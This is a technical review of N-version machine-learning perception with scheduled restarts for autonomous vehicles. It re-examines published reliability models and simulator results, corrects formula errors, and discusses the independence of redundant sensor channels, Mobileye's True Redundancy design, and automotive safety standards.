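The second system has six versions instead of four, restarts them on a timer, and needs four matching outputs instead of three. These numbers come from the replica counts for proactive recovery. Mendonça and colleagues don't report results for six versions without restarts or four versions with them, so their comparison can't show which change mattered.

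However, their appendix lists the reliability formula for every state, which is enough to estimate the missing cases. The same method reproduces their 0.823 to within about 0.001. It gives roughly 0.76 for six versions without restarts, which is lower than for four, and about 0.94 for four versions with restarts, which is no worse than for six. In this model, the whole improvement comes from the restarts, and the two additional versions add nothing measurable.

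Without clock-triggered rejuvenation, most modules are compromised most of the time. Mendonça and colleagues assume that it takes 1,523 seconds to compromise a module but 3,000 seconds for a compromised one to crash. Since repairs follow crashes, modules are compromised faster than they are repaired, and all four are compromised about half the time. A compromised module is wrong on half of its inputs in this study, so the voter often receives too few correct outputs to decide correctly.

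Some of the state values are odd. Four healthy modules have a reliability of 0.95, but two healthy and two compromised modules have 0.96. This happens because the model counts it as a success when the voter gives no output, and because Mendonça and colleagues assume that compromised modules err independently of all the others, whereas healthy ones share half their errors. Compromising two modules therefore makes three matching errors slightly less likely. It also makes correct outputs much rarer, but that doesn't lower the reliability score. The independence assumption also explains why raising α, the error overlap between healthy modules, from 0.1 to 1 lowered the four-version system's reliability by only 1.5 per cent. Its modules were seldom healthy enough for α to apply.

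The formula for four compromised modules has an error that instead understates the benefit of restarts. It counts three ways for exactly three of the four modules to be wrong, but there are four. Correcting this lowers the reliability without restarts from 0.823 to about 0.79.

Mendonça and colleagues also report that the six-version system with restarts was less reliable than the four-version system without them when the mean time to compromise a module was under 525 seconds or over 6,000 seconds, and when compromised modules were wrong no more than 30 per cent of the time. They explain that below the lower time limit, modules are compromised faster than the 600-second restart cycle can restore them, and that above the upper limit, restarts have little left to repair. But the different voting rules also play a part. With every module healthy, the six-version system has a reliability of 0.945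 and the four-version system 0.950, so the six-version system must be less reliable when compromises are rare enough, whether or not restarts help. The limits therefore apply to these two designs, not to restarts in general.

### One, two and three versions

The later study by Wen and colleagues is better designed for this question, because each system appears with and without scheduled restarts. Reactive restarts operate in both cases. The published reliabilities are:

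| System | Without scheduled restarts | With a restart every 300 s |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two versions | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three versions | 0.903 | 0.953 |

Scheduled restarts raise reliability in every row. The gain is largest for a single version, at 7 percentage points, and a single version with restarts is more reliable than three versions without them. Wen and colleagues note that this holds as long as a healthy module is wrong on less than 10 per cent of inputs.

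The two-version system ranks first only because its voter may withhold an output without penalty. Without scheduled restarts, its score of 0.944 combines correct outputs on about 75 per cent of inputs with no output on another 19 per cent. With restarts, it is correct on about 86 per cent and gives no output on 11 per cent. A single version is correct on 85 per cent of inputs without restarts and 92 per cent with them.

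In the parameter study, more frequent restarts always raised reliability, while varying the length of a restart from almost zero to three seconds made very little difference. As the error rate of a compromised module rose from 10 to 60 per cent, reliability fell by less than 4 per cent in systems with scheduled restarts, but by 27 per cent in the single-version system without them. When healthy modules were wrong on more than a fifth of inputs, restoring compromised modules raised reliability only slightly.

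### An extra factor in the three-version formula

The three-version figures inherit the mistake that raised the reliability of three healthy networks from 0.947 to 0.989. When Wen and colleagues apply the cited formula for two-of-three voting to three modules in the same condition, they write the reliability as

1 − [3αp(1 − α) + α²]p,

which multiplies the first term by p a second time. Because p is small, this removes most of the failures. In the same way, three compromised modules get 0.927 instead of 0.799.

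The published values can't be right, regardless of whether the formula's assumptions hold. They give a system with three compromised modules a reliability of 0.927, higher than the 0.882 for a system with two healthy modules and one compromised one. They also imply that an attacker who had already compromised two modules would raise the system's reliability from 0.816 to 0.927 by compromising the third.

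The formulas for mixtures of healthy and compromised modules don't have the extra factor, but they make a smaller change to the cited formula, using 1 minus an average error rate instead of 1 − α for the chance that the remaining module is right. The table compares the published values with two corrections. One replaces only the two values with the extra factor, and the other applies the cited formula's reasoning to every state. The figures with restarts depend on a reconstruction of the model, in which all three modules are healthy about 70 per cent of the time.

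| Three-version system | Published | Extra factor removed | Same reasoning in every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three healthy | 0.989 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Two healthy, one compromised | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| One healthy, two compromised | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.840 |
| Three compromised | 0.927 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Overall, without scheduled restarts | 0.903 | 0.861 | 0.873 |
| Overall, with scheduled restarts | 0.953 | about 0.92 | about 0.93 |

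After the correction, restarts still raise reliability by about 6 percentage points. Adding versions helps much less. With restarts, one version has a reliability of 0.920, and adding two more raises this by about one percentage point at most, compared with more than three in the published figures.

The mistake also explains a result that puzzled Wen and colleagues. When they lengthened the mean time to compromise a module from 100 to 1,000 seconds, the three-version system without scheduled restarts became less reliable, even though slower attacks should do less harm. They suggested that modules were moving quickly into the compromised state and staying there, which is true but should lower reliability. A fast attacker keeps all three modules compromised nearly all the time, and the formula assigns that state a reliability of 0.927. With the extra factor removed, reliability rises from about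 0.80 to 0.84 over the same range.

A direct test could have caught this. Wen and colleagues had three healthy networks, three damaged ones and 12,630 labelled images, so they could have counted how often the vote was wrong in each state. The state values they publish are the results of the formulas, not of such a count. (An earlier preprint prints α as 0.444, but its state values also follow from 0.370.)

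The three-version results also assume that the modules share one timer and are compromised one at a time. The overall 0.903 is exactly the average of the four state values, which means the system spends equal time in each state. That happens only if one module is compromised every 1,523 seconds on average, however many are still healthy. This suits an attacker who works on one module at a time. Bit flips would strike each module separately, and separate timers would lower the published 0.903 to about 0.876. Neither timer model covers an attacker who uses one PyTorch vulnerability to take over all three modules at once.

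Wen and colleagues also measured α only between healthy networks but applied it to compromised ones. This implies that a healthy and a compromised module are both wrong on 5.6 per cent of inputs. The healthy module is wrong on only 6.3 per cent in total, so the compromised one would have to repeat almost nine tenths of the healthy one's errors. An intruder who controlled two modules could even make them agree on a false output every time.

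### Where the 1,523 seconds come from

Every result so far depends on how long a module stays healthy. Both studies take their figure for this, 1,523 seconds, from *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022). Wen and colleagues describe it as an estimate of the mean time to compromise a module, but it measures something else.

Oboril and colleagues, at Intel and Mobileye, estimated how often perception errors lead to collisions. A missed vehicle is harmless if it is pulling away, so they multiplied the rate of dangerous misses by the probability of being in a situation where a miss would cause a crash. To get the rate, they ran a lidar detector called PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings from Lyft's cars. They found three misses serious enough to cause severe or fatal injuries, lasting 17 frames in total, or one frame every 296 seconds. To get the probability, they used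 drone recordings of German motorways, where a car was close behind a slower or braking vehicle about a fifth of the time. Combining the two gives one frame with a crash-causing miss every 1,523 seconds.

The figure is therefore a calculated time between severe collisions. The detector missed three objects while working as trained, with no attack and no change to its weights. A restart can't fix such misses, so the time between them would also have been the wrong quantity.

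The figure is also rough for its original purpose. Oboril and colleagues counted each frame as a new situation, although the 17 frames belonged to three events. Counting events instead would give about 8,600 seconds, and the six-version system of Mendonça and colleagues lost its advantage above 6,000 seconds. Oboril and colleagues also assumed the worst case, in which every missed vehicle was standing still and the car was driving at the speed limit. They warned that their academic detector was chosen only to illustrate the method and that a real car's perception should be much better.

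Mendonça and colleagues say that most of their parameters are hard to find in the literature, and Wen and colleagues call these times "naturally hard to estimate and highly scenario-dependent". Both groups rightly vary them over wide ranges. But the default results, including every figure in the tables above, assume that an attack or fault corrupts the car's perception roughly every 25 minutes, and no published measurement supports this or any other rate.

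### Driving with damaged detectors

The simulator tests measure collisions instead of calculating reliability from formulas. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (2024), Wen, Mendonça and colleagues tested voting without restarts in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car followed a single-lane route through one of CARLA's towns, behind another vehicle. Its detectors were the small, medium and large sizes of YOLOv5.

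To compromise a detector, they replaced a randomly chosen weight with a value between −100 and 300, a range ten times as wide as in the traffic-sign experiment. One damaged detector filled the image with boxes around things that weren't there. The voter accepted a box only if two detectors gave it the same label and their boxes had an intersection over union above 0.8. If no two detectors agreed, the voter gave no output, and the car kept its speed and steering. Each system drove the route ten times. Where the table gives two numbers, each comes from a different choice of detectors.

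| Working detectors | Runs with a collision | Average frame of first collision |
|---|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 for each size | – |
| One compromised | 9 for each size | 89 to 119 |
| Two healthy | 0 | – |
| One healthy, one compromised | 6 and 7 | 64 and 66 |
| Two compromised | 9 | 64 |
| Three healthy | 0 | – |
| Two healthy, one compromised | 0 and 0 | – |
| One healthy, two compromised | 5 and 7 | 272 and 335 |
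| Three compromised | 8 | 187 |

The vehicle never collided in 20 runs with one of its three detectors compromised, so the vote masked the fault. This is good evidence for redundancy but not for diversity, because with three copies of the same detector, the two healthy copies would also outvote a damaged one, and their boxes would match perfectly. A test of diversity needs situations that a healthy detector gets wrong, and no healthy detector caused a collision on this route.

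The two-version results contradict the reliability model. The model gives one healthy and one compromised module a reliability of 0.944, slightly above the 0.937 of a single healthy one. In the simulator, the car never collided with a single healthy detector, but it collided in most runs with the pair. Each run began with the car already moving, close behind the other vehicle. When the two detectors disagreed, the voter gave no output and the car continued at the same speed. The first collisions with the pair came even earlier than those with a single compromised detector. A reliability score that counts the absence of output as success therefore ranks these systems in the wrong order for a car that has no safe response to it.

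### Driving with scheduled restarts

For the 2025 study, Wen and colleagues added restarts and used eight routes in four simulated towns. They drove each route five times with scheduled restarts and five times without, always with three versions of YOLOv5. Each run lasted only about 30 seconds, so they sped up the failures and restarts. A healthy detector was compromised after 8 seconds on average and a compromised one stopped after 16, while scheduled restarts occurred every 3 seconds, one detector at a time.

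They derive the 8 seconds from Oboril and colleagues, whose result they describe as 0.4 hours in 1.4 hours of recording. The same ratio gives between 8 and 9 seconds for a 30-second run, which is probably how they chose the figure. But the length of the recordings is unrelated to how often a fault occurs, so the 8 seconds is best regarded as a setting that ensures several faults per run.

The system with restarts had no collisions in 40 runs, while the system without them had collisions in 33. Without restarts, the car was in collision for an average of 34 per cent of the frames. The difference is too large to be due to chance. However, 40 runs is a small sample for judging safety, because a system that collided in 7 per cent of runs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 40 without a collision.

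Wen and colleagues then varied the restart interval on one of the routes, again with five runs each:

| Restart interval | Runs with a collision | Average frame of first collision | Frames in collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0 of 5 | – | 0% |
| 5 s | 1 of 5 | 526 | 1.3% |
| 7 s | 2 of 5 | 246 | 8.9% |
| 9 s | 3 of 5 | 270 | 10.4% |
| No scheduled restarts | 4 of 5 | 299 | 9.7% |

Collisions rose steadily with the interval between restarts, as the model predicts, although five runs are too few to distinguish neighbouring rows. At 9 seconds, slightly longer than the mean time to compromise a detector, the restarts had almost no visible effect.

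Wen and colleagues also conclude that restarts delay the first collision, from frame 287 on average to frame 347. The data don't support this, because the 287 is an average over all eight routes, while the 347 comes from only one. On that route, the car without restarts first collided at frame 299, later than it did with a restart interval of 7 or 9 seconds. The average with restarts is higher only because of a single collision at frame 526.

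The faults in these runs were corrupted weights, which a restart removes completely. The experiment therefore shows that regular restarts can keep a majority of the versions healthy when a restart can remove the damage and restarts are frequent enough. It didn't include altered road signs, mistakes learned in training, or an attacker who returns after a restart. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they used few scenarios, without changes in traffic or surroundings, and didn't consider computing load, energy or cost.

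The test exaggerated the downtime from restarts because it sped up everything except the half-second restart time. One of the three detectors was therefore unavailable for about a sixth of each run, compared with 0.17 per cent of the time when a restart occurs every 300 seconds.

The test was also too easy in another respect. In the mathematical model, the clock picks a module to restart at random, but in the simulator it picked a compromised one with a probability of 2/3. If one of the three detectors is compromised, random restarts take three attempts on average to reach it, compared with one and a half under the simulator's rule. Wen and colleagues chose this rule to balance the needs of compromised and healthy modules. To follow it, a real car would have to identify which detectors are compromised, but restarts are scheduled because it may be unable to do so. A fair test would choose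 modules at random or use a detection method with realistic errors.

### The missing single-version test

The simulator tests include one version without restarts, and three versions with and without restarts. They don't include one version with restarts, so they can't show whether the car needed three versions.

The mathematical model includes this comparison, and it favours the single version more than the simulator results would suggest. One version with restarts beats three without them, and after the correction it comes within about a percentage point of three with them. A single detector would also receive all the restarts that three detectors have to share. With the simulator's settings, a detector restarted every 3 seconds would be compromised for about 17 per cent of its working time.

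It would also leave the car without perception for half a second in every three, which is the main argument for having more versions. The reliability model understates this problem because it averages over time, so a blind half-second counts as a small loss. In traffic, a short gap at the wrong moment can matter more than many scattered errors. A simulation could measure how often it does. It could also test a single version with a clean standby copy that takes over during the restart, or three identical copies of the best detector, to separate the benefit of diversity from that of redundancy.

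Such tests would need little new work, because Wen's *Enhancing System Reliability via Multi-Version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation* links to the simulation's code, settings and data. The 2026 follow-up, *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, addresses how to measure the reliability of several detectors object by object instead of image by image. Its measures could help explain why a car using a particular combination of detectors collides, but they don't cover the restarts.

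All of these results also assume that the voter and the restart mechanism never fail. A single version needs no voter, so the comparison should count the voter's failures against the multi-version system. With the corrected figures, a voter that was wrong one time in a hundred would cancel most or all of the advantage of three versions over one. The argument that a voter is simple enough to verify formally is convincing for comparing two labels, but less convincing for detected objects, because the voter must also match boxes, apply a threshold, detect which modules have stopped and change its rule accordingly.

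When only one module is working, Wen and colleagues' voter accepts its output without comparison. An intruder who controls one module could therefore win the vote by making the other two stop answering at the same time, without corrupting a second module. Reactive restarts would bring them back within about a second, unless the intruder could keep crashing them. The restart mechanism is an even more valuable target, because if an attacker replaced its stored copies of the modules, it would install the corrupted versions one after another, on schedule.

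## What it takes to show independence in a real vehicle

In the driving simulator, 40 runs without a collision could show only that the car collides in fewer than about 7 per cent of runs. Approving a car for public roads takes evidence of far rarer failures, and getting that evidence by testing the complete system may take more driving than any manufacturer can afford. If failures are independent, engineers can instead test two moderately reliable channels, each a set of sensors and the models that interpret their data, and multiply their failure rates, though most of the claimed reliability then comes from the multiplication rather than the tests.

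### How many trials a claim takes

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and no trial affects another. It completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, which requires

n ≥ −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p.

After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The trials must be representative of real driving, and the system must stay the same throughout, so an update to the models restarts the count.

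Showing that a whole system fails at most once in a million trials takes about 3 million trials. Showing that each of two channels fails at most once in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials per channel. If the channels fail independently, they fail together at most once in a million trials. (Each result has its own chance of being wrong, so 95 per cent confidence in both takes about 3,700 trials per channel.)

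These short tests are weak evidence about joint failures. If engineers run both channels on the same 3,000 inputs and neither fails, they can conclude only that both fail together less than once in a thousand trials. The remaining factor of 1,000 comes from assuming independence. To support that assumption with data, engineers would have to show that the channels share at most one in a thousand of their failures, which takes about 3,000 failures of one channel with none shared by the other. At one failure per thousand trials, that requires 3 million trials, as many as testing the whole system.

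Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, reach the same conclusion by calculating how much data it takes to show that a correlation is close to zero. They also show how quickly a small correlation removes the benefit. If each channel fails with a small probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, both fail with probability of about ρp + p². For a target of one joint failure in a million trials, this gives:

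| Correlation between failures | Permitted failure rate of each channel | Failure-free trials per channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,600 | 4,900 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 600,000 | 1.8 million |

The bottom row is close to what Gottschalk and colleagues measured. They trained pairs of small networks on separate halves of the training data, with different architectures and different initialization methods. The correlation between the networks' errors was still 0.58 on handwritten letters and 0.65 on CIFAR-10 photographs. Of these three changes, separating the data reduced the correlation most, although both halves came from one collection with one set of labels. On the eighth of the images where the two networks were jointly most confident, the correlation was 0.99 or higher, which is the pattern mislabelled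 test images would produce.

Gottschalk and colleagues could train the correlation down to zero, but this made the individual networks less accurate. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit worked better, though not well enough to achieve the savings that independence would allow. They call their results preliminary, and the different views are a poor substitute for a camera and a lidar, which measure different physical quantities.

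They also estimated what a direct test would cost in Germany, where a government ethics commission holds that approving automated cars is justifiable only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers. In 2019, German traffic averaged one death per 250 million kilometres. On their most favourable assumptions, testing a car's perception against a stricter limit would take 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of the country's economic output that year. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million images and roughly €40 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between the channels would raise it to 37 billion images and roughly €29 billion.

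### Mobileye's two subsystems

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has based a commercial design on this argument. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a camera subsystem and a radar–lidar subsystem that each produce a complete model of the surroundings. The usual alternative, sensor fusion, combines all the data into one model, so there are no separate outputs to test. According to Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the company ran one fleet of development cars with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared the combination to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once.

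Mobileye says that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. It concludes that it can validate each subsystem separately, on recorded data, against a much easier target. It says this requires tens of thousands of hours of data per subsystem, compared with hundreds of millions of hours for a fused system after every software update.

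A calculation by Jack Weast of Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, shows where figures of this size come from. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, estimates that a human driver causes an injury accident about once in 50,000 hours and sets a goal of 10 million hours between dangerous sensing failures. If each subsystem achieves 10,000 hours, he multiplies the two to get 100 million. By the 3/n rule, showing 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours of failure-free driving, and showing 100 million takes 300 million, which agrees with Mobileye's estimates. (Weast calls the result 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but his own figures give 2,000 times.)

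Multiplying the two subsystems' average hours between failures gives the average time between overlapping failures only if the failures have a particular duration. Two independent subsystems that each fail once in 10,000 hours will have overlapping failures about once in 100 million hours if each failure lasts half an hour. If each failure lasts one second, they will overlap about once in 180 billion hours. But if each failure lasts 12 hours, as it might when mud on a lens or a misaligned sensor goes unnoticed, they will overlap about once in 4 million hours, which misses Weast's goal even if the subsystems are perfectly independent.

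The goal also allows few shared failures. If the subsystems shared 1 per cent of their failures, the car would fail about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as claimed but still 20 times less often than Weast's human driver. If they shared 37 per cent, as the traffic-sign networks did on average, the car would fail about once in 27,000 hours, more often than the human. Those networks all processed the same camera images, so a camera and a lidar should share far fewer failures. Both the safety claim and the saving in test data depend on how many failures the subsystems share, but none of Mobileye's descriptions of the design gives a measured figure.

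By 2024, Mobileye no longer relied on failure rates alone to argue that its system was safe. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) keep the requirement that a car should go at least as long between failures as human drivers do. They add that the system should eliminate unreasonable risk, and that its provider should be open about which risks it considers reasonable. These additions address a weakness of averages, which can look good even if a car repeatedly makes a mistake that any careful driver would avoid, but they don't provide the missing evidence about joint failures.

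### Causes that separate sensors share

There are good physical reasons to expect a camera and a radar–lidar subsystem to fail at different times. Darkness affects a camera much more than a lidar, and large metal plates on the road may cause errors in a radar but not a camera. Mobileye also uses different methods within each subsystem. For example, its camera subsystem detects vehicles both by their appearance and by triangulating between several cameras.

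Bad weather can still affect both subsystems. As in the earlier example of two models in fog, they would fail together more often than the product of their overall failure rates, even if they failed independently within each kind of weather. Testing in heavy snow would reveal much of this dependence quickly, because failures there are frequent. Engineers would still need to know how often customers drive in such snow and to identify every other condition that affects both subsystems.

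*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists objections that can defeat a safety argument. These include common causes, such as a shared external system like GPS and situations that are difficult for several sensors. Labels are another possible common cause. If annotators use camera images to decide which lidar points belong to a pedestrian, a pedestrian they overlook in the image will be unlabeled in the training and test sets for both sensors.

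The subsystems also feed the same planner, so separating their sensors does not protect against an error in the planner's rules. Mobileye filters both models of the surroundings through Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), its set of formal rules for keeping a safe distance and responding to danger. RSS assumes, for instance, a limit on how hard the car ahead will brake. If that limit is wrong for an icy road, the car may follow too closely even when both subsystems have measured the distance correctly.

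Radar and lidar can't check the colour of a traffic light or the number on a speed limit sign, so a claim of independence has to cover each kind of object and each kind of error separately.

The rule for combining the subsystems matters too. Multiplying the two miss rates is right only if the car responds whenever either subsystem detects something, so it also responds to the false alarms of both. Weast regards unnecessary braking as mainly a matter of comfort if other drivers keep a safe distance, but many don't, and ISO 21448, a standard discussed below, uses unintended braking as an example of a hazard. Mobileye's *Driving AI* describes a different rule for decisions where three systems might give three different answers. A primary system proposes a path, a guardian checks it, and a fallback supplies another path if the check fails. The car is then in danger if the guardian approves a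 bad path, or if it rejects the primary's path and the fallback's is bad, so joint errors remain the main concern.

Oboril and colleagues reduce the burden of proof in another way, but they too assume independence. They calculate that human drivers on German motorways cause an accident with severe or fatal injuries about once in 130,000 hours, and their goal for an automated car is at least a million hours between such accidents. Since a missed vehicle leads to a crash only in certain traffic situations, they conclude that perception can be allowed one severe miss every 200,000 hours. This assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones. The assumption could fail when a lorry throws up spray, because the spray hides the lorry from a car following closely, which would have to react if the lorry braked.

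### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, gives each safety requirement an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. A developer may divide a requirement between redundant elements and give each a lower level, such as two elements at level B instead of one at level D, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent. To show this, the developer has to analyse dependent failures, which include failures with a common cause, such as the loss of a shared power supply, and failures of one element that cause another to fail.

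This procedure determines how carefully engineers must develop each element. It doesn't entitle them to multiply the error rates of two neural networks, and redundancy doesn't always lower the integrity level. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example in which several sensor channels vote on whether the car should make an emergency stop, to guard against both missed objects and false alarms, and each channel must still keep its original integrity level. The paper compares this with BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which normally drives using a fusion of all its sensors. Individual sensor channels check the car's state against safety limits, and the car switches to a safe fallback path if it violates two or more of those limits. In Mobileye's *When It Comes to AV Safety Experience Counts*, Shashua also recommends using fusion for ordinary driving and separate channels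 for safety, calling fusion good for comfort but bad for safety.

Most shared errors of learned models fall under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a network that misreads a faded sign. The standard requires developers to look for conditions that trigger such errors, set an acceptable level of remaining risk, and show that the car meets it in known and unknown situations. In its worked example, an emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developer calculates the human rate from traffic statistics and converts it into a distance for test drives, assuming that unintended braking occurs at random and at a constant rate.

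*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to shorten these drives, including redundancy. It finds gaps or other serious shortcomings in every approach, and no alternative that could fully replace driving on real roads. How much redundancy helps depends on the architecture and the choice of sensors. The paper also points to an inconsistency in how the industry treats more automated cars. A draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that cars that drive themselves under limited conditions need about as much road testing as cars that a driver supervises at all times. But if developers derived the test distance for the more automated cars the same way as for the supervised ones, it would be too long to drive.

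ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both car standards to AI components. It allows redundancy as one measure in a safety argument, but the developer must provide evidence that it works. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is more cautious, and in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning it advises against lowering the assurance level of parts within a learned component until the industry has more experience. Differences in architecture, training data or sensors are not enough under any of these documents to show that two learned models are sufficiently independent, so the developer has to make the case for each system.

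### Extra versions and cheaper alternatives

Three networks of equal size need about three times the computation, weight memory and energy of one. If they run side by side, the voter must wait for the slowest. If they share a processor, their running times add up, and at 30 images a second all three must finish within 33 milliseconds. Separating the sensors costs even more because it requires a second set of sensors, a second body of labelled data and a second development programme. Mobileye recovers part of this cost by also using its camera technology in SuperVision, a driver-assistance product.

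Networks with low-precision weights need much less computing power. *Efficient and Fault-tolerant Object Localization and Classification* (Ishii, Su and colleagues, 2024) restricted each weight to −1, 0 or 1 and arranged six small networks in three pairs. The two networks in a pair are identical, so a difference between their outputs reveals a hardware fault. The system then leaves that pair out, and the remaining pairs vote on the result. On two sets of road images, the system was about as accurate as a full-precision network.

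Ishii and colleagues report 79.7 and 89.5 per cent less computation than three full-precision copies would need. Their formula for counting operations gives these percentages for a comparison with a single full-precision network, so the savings over three copies would be about 93 and 97 per cent. They calculated the number of operations and did not measure energy or delay. The design tolerates hardware faults with little computation, but it does not protect much against shared misreadings, because all the small networks started from the weights of one full-precision network and trained on the same data.

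A runtime monitor checks a network's input, internal activity or output for signs that the output is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues explain that engineers keep such monitors simple so they can be highly reliable. A monitor that detects 63 per cent of a network's errors blocks as many as a second version with an error overlap of 0.37 would, possibly with far less computation. To compare the two fairly, engineers must also count the correct outputs each withholds.

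Monitors have a similar independence problem, because the images that mislead a network may also mislead its monitor. Ferreira and colleagues expect deliberately altered inputs to fool general-purpose monitors. They also recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong outputs it detects, whereas much research tests whether it recognises unfamiliar images. A monitor that detects an error doesn't supply the right answer, so the car still needs a safe response.

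A car can also carry several models and run only the one that suits the situation. In *Data-driven Adaptive ML-enabled Edge-cloud System Framework for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Systems*, Cho and Ko tested this with complete driving systems in simulation. They used 10,000 random scenarios to train a decision tree that chooses between two systems, and another 90,000 to test it. Switching gave a higher driving score than either system alone. It improved safety by 2.6 per cent and doubled computational efficiency compared with a single-model baseline.

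How the system chooses a model matters a great deal. In an earlier test, Cho and Ko used a simple rule that ran a large neural network within 50 metres of a junction and a basic rule-based driver elsewhere, and this did worse than using the large network for the whole drive. The decision tree relies on more than 400 features of each scenario. In a real car, the perception system would have to supply many of them, so a perception error could also lead to the wrong choice of model. Only one model runs at a time, so there is no second output to reveal the mistake and no other model already running to take over if the active one has to restart.
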